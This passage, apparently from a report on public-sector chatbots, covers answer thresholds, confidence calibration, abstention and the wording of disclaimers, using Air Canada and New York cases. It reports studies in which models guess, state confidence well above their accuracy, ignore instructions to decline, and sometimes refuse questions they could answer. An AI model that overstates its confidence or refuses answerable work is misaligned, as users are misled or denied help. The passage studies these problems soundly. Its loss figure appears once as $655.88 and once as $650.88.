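A wrong answer about the refund leaves the customer $655.88 worse off than a right one, enough to pay for 82 handovers. The loss from a wrong answer to the minor question would pay for fewer than two.

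The 47% threshold lets the chatbot send some answers that are more likely wrong than right, because a handover costs $8 and delivers an answer worth only $5. If the chatbot could decline and the user simply went away, neither better nor worse off, it should answer only when p is above L/(B + L), which is 67% for the minor question and 99.2% for the refund. But few users simply go away. Some phone, which brings back the $8 cost, and others guess and may suffer the loss anyway.

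The $650.88 is also the loss to a customer who acted on the answer. If only one in ten customers did, the average loss, L, would be about $65 and the threshold would fall to about 89%.

The staff error rate matters even more. If e were 20%, as it was on the Canadian tax agency's recorded general calls about business taxes, the threshold for the refund question would be about 79%. That comparison is correct, but it would be a poor reason to be satisfied with the chatbot. The operator should also measure e on the questions it would hand over to staff, since questions that are hard for the chatbot may be hard for staff too.

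### Who pays for a mistake

The operator pays its staff, but the user usually bears the loss from a wrong answer, so an operator that counts only its own costs will tend to set the threshold too low. If one misled customer in 50 gets compensation, Air Canada's expected loss from a wrong refund answer is about $13, and the rule gives a threshold of about 56%. A US federal agency that expects to win every estoppel case can set L close to zero. Once L is below $3, H/(B + L) is greater than 1, and the agency would let its chatbot answer everything.

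An operator can also be too cautious. If it must pay for wrong answers but loses nothing by staying silent, it spends the least by never answering. The US Supreme Court feared in *Richmond* that this kind of liability would lead to less advice.

A public body should count the whole loss, whoever bears it. L for New York's wrong answer about tips has to include the tips that waiters would lose. Counting everyone's costs can also lower the threshold. If a handover means an hour on hold and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, H rises to $28 and the threshold for the refund question falls to 95.7%.

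### Ways to estimate p

The simplest way to estimate p is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This takes almost no extra effort, but the percentage is generated text, just like the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model learns how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

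Another way to estimate the chatbot's uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see how well the answers agree. If four of five answers put the refund deadline at 90 days and one says the customer must apply before travelling, the agreement is 80%. Differently worded answers can mean the same thing, so a method called semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and then calculates −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The result is 0 if all five agree and about 0.5 if they split four to one. According to the review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), prompting alone does not reliably correct overconfidence, but combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

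The operator can also add a separate step that checks whether the answer is right or whether the retrieved text supports it. The model that drafted the answer can do this check itself. But in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking did not consistently beat a simpler score based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer.

Conformal methods use any of these scores to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. In outline, the operator runs the chatbot on questions with known answers and records each score and whether the answer was right. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate among answers scoring above it stays within a target, allowing for chance. For the refund question, where the target is 1.2%, the operator would need about 245 answers above the threshold, all correct, to be 95% sure of meeting it.

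The guarantee is an average over all questions, so the chatbot can meet it and still do poorly on one topic. It also requires future questions to resemble the graded ones, and a new law can suddenly change that. Researchers are trying to relax this requirement, for example in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026).

Agreement between repeated answers has a serious weakness as a test for official chatbots, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The ten identical wrong answers The Markup received about housing vouchers would have scored 100% for agreement. A checker that compares answers with an outdated page will also approve wrong answers that match the page. These methods can detect guessing, but they can't detect errors in the source.

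### How well the estimates work

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of the answers a calibrated chatbot gives with 90% confidence, 90% are right. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers with 90% confidence and eight are right. Researchers would measure the mismatch in three main ways:

- The calibration gap is average confidence minus accuracy, here 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A positive gap means overconfidence.
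- Expected calibration error sorts answers into bands of similar confidence, takes the size of the gap in each band and averages them, weighted by the number of answers. This stops overconfidence in one band from cancelling underconfidence in another. With a single band it is also 0.10.
- The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is (8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/10 = 0.17. If the chatbot had stated 80%, it would have scored 0.16, and lower is better.

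A chatbot's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help in choosing which answers to send. If it is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence, no threshold will separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The scores also have to tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

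Language models' stated confidence is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that they averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they had to guess the age at which a person would die. They stated a 34.2% chance that their guess was within a year of the correct age, but the true chance was 9.6%. Local rules tend to be harder for models than national ones, so a city's chatbot is probably more overconfident than a national government's.

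Newer models vary a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent Google models in the test, had the worst score, at 0.367. It is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an operator with a tight budget might well choose a model like it.

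In the closest test to an official chatbot's work, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models searched through financial documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put its confidence at 90% or more for all 123 answers but got only 83% right, so a 90% threshold would have stopped none of its errors. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was a much better guide to accuracy. Its answers with at least 90% confidence were right 95% of the time, while those between 80% and 89% were right only 65% of the time. Sending only the answers with at least 90% confidence would have kept 97 of its 123 answers and roughly halved the error rate, from 11% to 5%.

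That is a useful gain, but 5% is still about four times the error rate that would be acceptable for the refund question if staff made no mistakes. The test was small. Its automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the models were probably less overconfident than these figures suggest. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the six models were at least 80% confident in 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional rescoring lowered that share to about half.

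Checking whether several answers agree is usually a better way to judge a chatbot's reliability than asking it for a percentage. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested both approaches with Llama-3.3-70B on questions about tables. Asking the model to judge itself gave an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.57, barely better than chance. Methods that compared several answers reached 0.74 to 0.75 and cut the expected calibration error by 50–70%. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that read images as well as text. These models stated the maximum confidence in 80.7% of usable responses, whether right or wrong, and methods that compared the meaning of repeated answers were the most consistent.

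Even two answers can help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer 4,326 short factual questions twice. If the same model judged its two answers inconsistent, it declined. The table gives shares of all questions without and with this check, with the wrong answers worked out from the published scores:

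| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 55% → 63% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones. That would be an excellent trade for an operator, though the check doubles the cost of each answer and adds a third step to compare the answers. The questions were obscure, so a chatbot given the right page should start from much higher accuracy.

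### Why models guess

Models often answer when they should decline. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. Developers who train and choose models by these scores end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

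The paper proposes stating a threshold t in the question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint) and 9 for 90%. For the refund question's 98.8%, it would be about 81.

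The scoring rule can change which of two older models ranks higher. In the 2026 paper's test, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Ordinary scoring ranks o4-mini higher. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer gives o4-mini −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5, and almost any operator would prefer GPT-5-mini. The comparison also suggests that incentives don't fully explain why models guess, since OpenAI produced a model that declined often while the popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

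Retrieval reduces guessing but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, so a model trained this way will still tend to guess when the search finds nothing useful. The 2025 paper also shows why the model's memory is a poor substitute for retrieval. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The same probably applies to city rules that appear on only one web page.

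An operator cannot rely on telling the chatbot to answer only when it is 98.8% sure, because models follow such instructions poorly. The four models in the 2026 paper declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but without the two-answer check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models answered almost every question even when the penalty was high enough that they should have declined most of them.

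The wording of the instruction can matter more than the size of the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which an explicit "I don't know" option made one small model, Llama-3-8B, decline far more questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule cannot ensure that the model accurately estimates its own chance of being right, so even a perfect incentive would not be enough.

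Applying the threshold in ordinary software outside the model is therefore safer. The operator can calibrate the confidence score on its own test questions. If answers with a stated confidence of 98% are right 82% of the time, the software treats 98% as 82%. Special training may work better where mistakes are very harmful, though few city governments will train their own model. One study cited in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that models trained for a single high penalty did better than an external threshold.

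### When the retrieved text lacks the answer

A search that compares meanings always returns the closest pages, even if none contains the answer. For the refund question, it might return a page that describes bereavement fares and the discount but doesn't say when to apply. Because the page is relevant, the model may fill in the deadline from its training data or make one up.

Telling the model to decline when the documents lack the answer is not enough. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" to such questions. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of them, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions that the documents did answer. Phi-4, the most cautious model, answered 40.0% of the unanswerable questions and refused 18.3% of the answerable ones.

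Insufficient text can even be worse than none. An earlier paper, *Sufficient Context* (2024), found that models decline to answer less often when they have retrieved text. In its most striking result, cited by Chen and colleagues, the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no text to 66.1% with insufficient text. A page on the right subject seems to make the model more likely to answer, even when the page lacks the needed fact.

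Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether the passages given to the model are sufficient to answer the question before it writes anything. Their checker tests whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies the passages, taken together, as sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model prompted to assess sufficiency directly. The checker takes about 37 milliseconds, so it adds little delay.

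The 12 models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the larger models behind many official chatbots probably decline more reliably. The checker gets about one comparison in six wrong, so it can catch many gaps, but its approval alone is not enough reason to send an answer to the refund question. If it finds a gap, the chatbot can search again before declining.

### A trusted archive or the open web

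The operator also decides where the chatbot may search. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this choice at Evrópuvefur, a state-funded service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. The service was preparing for Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks. Its chatbot answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of about 670 articles written by experts and approved by editors, and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers.

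| | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% (16 of 262) | 35% (65 of 187) |
| Publishable with minor edits, among those that answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The archive dated from 2011 to 2013 and often had nothing on the current debate. In 70% of the archive answers, the chatbot said the material was insufficient. When the archive did cover a question, the answers were at least as good as those from the web. The flag rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag archive articles only as outdated, and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Most flags also came from a single reviewer. Even so, a 35% flag rate is high for a service that people consult because they trust the university behind it.

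Users could not have spotted the problem from the text, because web answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse at answering the question, staying on topic or reading well in Icelandic. The chatbot had instructions to prefer reputable sites and avoid blogs and opinion columns, along with a list of trusted domains. In a separate experiment, that list only raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12% to 21%.

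An operator that wants its chatbot to use only certain sites should block the others in the search software. This is an easy choice for a city answering questions about its own rules, because the city publishes nearly all the relevant pages. The choice was harder for Evrópuvefur, because a public body that decides which newspapers are trustworthy during a referendum takes on considerable editorial power. In both cases, the best way to reduce excessive refusals is to add current articles to the archive. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers judged 89% of those from the archive and 85% of those from the web factually accurate. Neither accuracy rate would be high enough for the refund question without a further check.

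### Topic lists and confidence thresholds

A simpler approach is to list topics on which the chatbot always declines to answer or passes the user to a person. Lawyers can read and approve such a list, and it works even if the model's confidence doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. Aesthetify's keyword filter worked in a similar way.

The rule for answering can help to write the list. This table returns to the imaginary city from the discussion of testing, with B at $5, H at $8 and an assumed average loss for each topic:

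| Topic | Chatbot's error rate | Loss from a wrong answer | Acceptable error rate if staff are always right | If staff are wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an office or form | 2% | $10 | 53% | 58% |
| Fees and deadlines | 5% | $200 | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| Legal duties | 20% | $2,000 | 0.4% | 5.4% |

The chatbot should answer questions about offices, forms and legal duties. Whether it should also answer questions about fees and deadlines depends on how often staff make mistakes. If staff never made mistakes, the city should send these questions to them, but with a 5% staff error rate, the chatbot does well enough to answer them.

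However, a list can exclude too much. "What is the minimum wage?" is a question about legal duties, but its answer is short and stable, and sending everyone who asks it to the phone would be wasteful. The city could have a lawyer write the answer and let the chatbot send it word for word. A list can also miss legal questions that don't look like legal ones. An owner who asks how to split the tip jar on the payroll may not mention the law, so the program that sorts questions by topic has to identify hers as a legal question.

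A confidence threshold can separate easy questions from hard ones on the same topic, but it depends on an accurate estimate of p. If city staff were always right, the chatbot's answers on legal duties would need to be at least 99.6% reliable, and none of the confidence scores described above comes close to establishing that. On fees and deadlines, the error rate must fall from 5% to below 3.9%, which a check for agreement could plausibly achieve.

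The two methods therefore work best together, with the list covering topics where a mistake would do serious harm and a confidence threshold covering the rest. Before applying the threshold, the city should check that the retrieved text contains the answer. New York could have put tips, evictions and housing vouchers on a list within a day of The Markup's report, long before anyone could have calibrated a confidence score.

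### The cost of declining too often

Handing questions to staff can cost more than the wrong answers it prevents. Suppose the imaginary city receives a million questions and its staff always answer correctly. Handing over the 50,000 questions about legal duties would cost $400,000 and prevent 10,000 wrong answers that would have cost about $20 million. Handing over the 800,000 about offices and forms would cost $6.4 million and prevent 16,000 wrong answers that would have cost only $240,000.

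These sums use a cost of $8 for every handover, which is accurate only while staff have time. Once the phone line is full, each extra caller makes everyone else wait longer, and some give up. If a chatbot declined more questions and sent users to a line as overloaded as the US Social Security Administration's, many people would get no answer, including some with urgent problems that only a person could solve.

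When a city chatbot declines a question, the user may turn to a worse source, such as a general assistant that may search less reliable pages and will probably give some kind of answer. The city avoids making a mistake itself, but the user may be no safer. The city should therefore compare its chatbot with what people would do instead. It can find this out by asking a sample of users after a refusal.

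An operator can check whether its threshold is too strict by keeping the drafts the chatbot did not send and having experts grade a sample. For the refund question with perfect staff, the threshold is too strict if more than 98.8% of the withheld drafts were right. For the minor question, the limit is 47%, so if half of the withheld drafts were right, the chatbot is handing too many questions to staff.

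## Wording uncertainty and disclaimers

A chatbot can be confident enough to answer and still be wrong. If a city accepts a 5% error rate on questions about deadlines, one answer in 20 will be wrong. Users don't see the error rate or the chatbot's confidence score, so the city has to use the wording of the answer to show them which deadlines to check.

### Four kinds of wording

People tend to call any cautious sentence a disclaimer, but such sentences can tell the user quite different things. These examples all concern a bereavement fare:

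| Kind of wording | Example | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "Answers may be inaccurate." | Check every answer or none, because nothing marks the doubtful ones |
| Hedge on one claim | "I'm not sure whether you can apply after you travel." | Check that point and rely on the rest |
| Statement of what the answer depends on | "You can get this fare only if you apply before your trip ends." | Compare the condition with her own plans |
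| Notice of whether the institution will stand by the answer | "We will honour this answer if you book today." | Decide whether to go ahead or get confirmation first |

The disclaimer and the hedge are about the chance that the chatbot is wrong. The condition would belong in the answer even if the chatbot never made mistakes, because the airline treats early and late applicants differently. The notice is about who bears the loss. An agency may refuse to be bound by an answer that is almost certainly right, and an airline may honour one that is wrong.

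Operators often use one disclaimer to cover several different problems. New York City told users of its business chatbot not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. This could mean that the answers were often wrong, that they ignored the business owner's circumstances, or that the city would not be bound by them. An owner who knew the answers were often wrong could look up the law. If she knew they ignored her circumstances, she could add some facts to her question, and if she knew the city would not be bound, she could ask an official for a written reply.

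In paragraph 11 of its 2022 recommendation, ACUS said agencies should be transparent about the limitations of a tool's advice when the law is unclear or unsettled, or when how it applies depends especially on the facts. Agencies should also let users access the underlying statutes, rules and decisions through the tool, as far as practicable.

A chatbot should say when the law is unsettled, and if the answer depends on the user's circumstances, it should say which ones matter. The IRS's tax assistant should have done both when it told the car salesman that he could deduct the cost of his MBA. It could have said that courts have decided similar cases both ways, and that the result depends partly on whether the degree improves his skills in his present job or qualifies him for a new one. He could then have claimed the deduction knowing the risk, or asked an adviser.

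Paragraph 11 does not cover doubt about the chatbot's reliability. New York's law on accepting cash was clear, but the chatbot got it wrong. A city could fully comply with the paragraph and its chatbot could still give that answer without warning that it might be wrong.

### Whether people heed a disclaimer

The best evidence for disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which reports an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the specific problem.

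The reminder helped with the LSAT questions. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, the results were:

| | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% |
| Switched to the advice when it was wrong | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.17 | 1.62 |

A fixed one-sentence reminder did better here than highlighting the words the model was unsure of. But people still followed wrong advice 44% of the time, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Bo and colleagues also caution that the effect may fade as users learn to ignore a warning they see every time (alarm fatigue), and their participants saw it only four times. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas someone who asks a city's chatbot whether she can refuse cash may have no answer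 of her own to compare.

Other tests are less encouraging. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they remained just as convinced that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

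Flattery about a quarrel differs from a wrong refund rule, which a user can look up, but the experiment still gives operators reason to be cautious about judging a warning by what users think of the chatbot. The Government Digital Service found that most participants understood GOV.UK Chat could be inaccurate, but this does not show how many of them checked an answer.

Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is even less reliable. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, in bold or not at all. Placement made no significant difference to how much influence they reported. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the text more. The sample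 was small and mostly highly educated, so this is only weak evidence that a disclaimer can backfire.

A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered. In one study, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Cited sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

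Few of these studies involved an organisation's own chatbot, and an official name may well make people less sceptical. Still, the results suggest that a city should replace "answers may be inaccurate" with a warning about mistakes it knows its chatbot makes, such as "This chatbot may miss rules that changed in the past three months." A business owner who asks about the minimum wage in January would then have a reason to check the answer.

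### Whether people heed doubt inside an answer

Hedges have more effect than disclaimers, at least in experiments. In a 2024 study that Blanchard and colleagues include in their review, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and all of them could look things up. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another group, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

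People who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who saw the same answers without hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 68%, which was not a significant improvement. But people with no AI got 74%, so the first-person hedges only offset the harm done by the wrong answers. The hedges were added regardless of whether the answers were right, so a chatbot that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong should help people more.

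Small changes in wording can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
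| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few writers would see much difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so some of the gap between these two could be chance. The full range, from 0% to 96%, is far too wide for chance to explain. If an operator leaves the choice of phrase to a language model, the model's wording affects how many users will act on the answer.

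People are poor judges of whether an answer is right when its wording doesn't express uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that readers could not get from the text.

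Longer answers also made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, compared with 34 for its short ones. An official chatbot that surrounds a wrong deadline with three paragraphs of correct background may therefore persuade more people than one that gives only the wrong deadline.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") happened to match the model's confidence. People were noticeably better at estimating whether the model was right, but no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. A hedged official answer therefore needs a next step, such as a page that settles the point or an office to call.

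More detailed uncertainty displays do not necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relations within an answer made people less likely to check elsewhere, perhaps because they treated the display itself as a check. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers but did not meaningfully change agreement or checking.

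Much of the variation in whether people check a chatbot's answers comes from differences between users. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Eighty-two people consulted a source other than AI for every question, and 63 never did. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

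This is a problem for any operator that relies on the words "please check this answer", because some users would have checked anyway and many of the others habitually don't. The experiment did not test the effect of such a request, which might still persuade a few users who fall between these groups.

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. One version opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and a friendly closing line. When the chatbot was wrong, this tone roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it, though the estimate is imprecise and the effect on their overall accuracy was not significant. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions. Operators can easily avoid the risk by using a polite, neutral style.

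### Whether the words match the model's confidence

A hedge is useful only if it appears on the answers that warrant it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models used phrases such as "it is likely" consistently. A model did not have to use a phrase as a person would. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, an operator could learn to read "perhaps" as 90%.

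They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence from how often repeated answers contradicted it. They then averaged the confidence for each phrase and checked whether the average held for new questions. Depending on the model, it was off by 8 to 16 percentage points on the same kind of task and by 12 to 29 points on a different kind. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 8 and 12.

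If "probably" means 80% confidence when GPT-5 answers tax questions, it could mean a very different level on housing questions. For several models, much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the ranking of phrases became much less stable from task to task. A user can therefore learn something from whether a chatbot hedges, but much less from whether it says "likely" or "possibly".

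It is safer for the operator to write the phrases and let the software that applies the confidence threshold select among them. For example, when answering a question about fees, the software might send the answer alone if confidence is above 98%, add "Confirm this fee with the licensing office before you pay" between 90% and 98%, and refer the question to staff below 90%. Lawyers could approve the added sentence once, and testers could measure how often answers that include it are wrong.

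### The dispute over New York's notice

New York's experience shows why operators use disclaimers and how little disclaimers can achieve. After the press reports in 2024, the city posted a stronger notice that told users to double-check answers "using the provided links or by visiting MyCity Business", according to The Markup.

Operators have good reasons to post such a notice. Some people assume that an official chatbot cannot be wrong, and an operator that knows better would be dishonest not to tell them. The city could change the notice within days, while correcting the answers took much longer. A notice may also limit the operator's liability, although the Air Canada ruling and the German cases show that an operator should not count on this. The 2024 notice also named a website where an owner could look up the rule.

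Many answers came without links, so a café owner who followed the notice and double-checked whether she could refuse cash would have had to search the city's business site for the rule. The city had built the chatbot to save her that search. The owners most likely to need a free chatbot are also the least able to check its answers, because they have no lawyer or read English poorly.

The notice also contradicted how officials promoted the tool. At the panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the small business commissioner, said the chatbot "has garnered trust" and could serve people around the clock without putting them on hold. City Hall had advertised it as a way to avoid violations and fines, which are legal matters, but then told people not to treat its answers as legal advice.

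The chatbot's own answers made the message even less clear because they didn't caution users consistently. When a tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord failed to make repairs, the chatbot firmly said no. The Markup asked the same question twice and got two very different answers. The chatbot described itself as an AI language model and not a lawyer in only one of them.

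The waiters whose employer took their tips would never have seen a notice on the chatbot's page, so no notice could have protected them. This is the strongest reason not to treat a disclaimer as a substitute for accuracy. The city was right to post a notice, but it should have decided whether the chatbot was fit for release on the assumption that nobody would read the notice.

### When every answer carries a hedge

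An operator worried about mistakes may hedge every answer. In the imaginary city, the chatbot answers a million questions and gets 33,500 wrong. If every answer ends with "I may be wrong, so please consult a professional", a user who follows this advice will find a mistake about once in 30 checks. She will probably stop checking, and will then ignore the hedge on the answer that matters. If the city hedged only the answers about legal duties, where the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, she would find a mistake about once in five checks.

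Frequent hedging can also drive people away. In the 2024 medical experiment, first-person hedges on half of the answers lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. The experiment did not track where people turned instead. Some would presumably call the office, but others would get a confident answer from a less reliable source, such as a general assistant or an online forum.

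Words such as "generally" and "in most cases" are a quieter form of the same problem. "Shops must generally accept cash" is true in New York, but it leaves the café owner wondering whether hers is an exception. The operator can usually replace such a hedge once it knows where the doubt comes from:

- If the answer depends on the user's circumstances, the chatbot should ask about them or state the condition.
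- If the law is unsettled, it should explain which point is unsettled and what position the agency takes.
- If the retrieved pages do not contain the answer, it should search again, then decline or hand over.
- If a current official page settles the point, it should answer without a hedge.

A chatbot should hedge when there is doubt that the operator cannot remove, such as when a confidence score is slightly too low for a plain answer. Users are more likely to notice a hedge if the chatbot rarely uses one.

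### Air Canada's answer, rewritten

The first version below repeats the chatbot's mistake of saying customers could apply after they had travelled, and adds a disclaimer. The good version's detail about an imminent death comes from the chatbot's original answer, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal quoted it. Square brackets mark details the airline would fill in.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Poor | "You can travel now and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying your ticket. This chatbot can make mistakes." |
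| Better | "You usually can't claim a bereavement fare after you travel. Please check our bereavement policy." |
| Good | "We offer a reduced fare if a member of your immediate family has died or is about to die. You must ask for it before you complete your trip. We do not give the discount afterwards. This rule is on our 'Bereavement travel' page, updated on [date]. Before you pay for a ticket, call [number] and ask for the bereavement fare." |

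The disclaimer in the poor version gives Moffatt no reason to doubt the 90-day deadline in particular. The better version has the right rule, but "usually" suggests exceptions, so a grieving customer has to find the policy and work out whether an exception applies. With the good version, Moffatt would have known on the day of the death to ask for the bereavement fare before paying.

"Before you complete your trip" still leaves unclear whether someone who applies between two separately booked flights, as Moffatt did, can get the discount on one or both tickets. Air Canada writes the policy, so it should decide this and put the result in the answer instead of a hedge.

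### New York's answer, rewritten

These are three versions of what a café owner might have read in February 2024 if she had asked New York's chatbot whether she could refuse cash:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Poor | "Yes, you can make your café cashless. Do not use this response as legal advice." |
| Better | "No. Businesses in New York City must generally accept cash, although there are some exceptions. Check the city's rules." |
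| Good | "No. A café in New York City must accept cash from customers who pay in person. The rule is in section 20-840 of the city's Administrative Code and has applied since 19 November 2020. It does not cover orders by phone, by post or online. You can refuse cash at the counter only if you have a machine on site that puts customers' cash on a prepaid card without charging a fee. If you want to use one, call 311 to check the requirements before you change anything." |

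The better version would have prevented the violation, which matters most. The good version also shows the owner that her counter sales are covered and that she has a lawful way to stop handling cash.

Neither of the good answers includes a notice saying whether the institution will stand by it. Air Canada could easily add one, since it can choose to honour its own answers. New York could not promise to let a shop refuse cash, but it could promise not to fine an owner for a first violation if she had followed the chatbot's answer. An institution unwilling to make such a promise should say so, as ACUS recommends.

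A wrong rule in this format would look more convincing than in the poor versions, because it would come with a section number, a date and a phone number. Software should therefore copy the source and date from the operator's records instead of letting the model write them.

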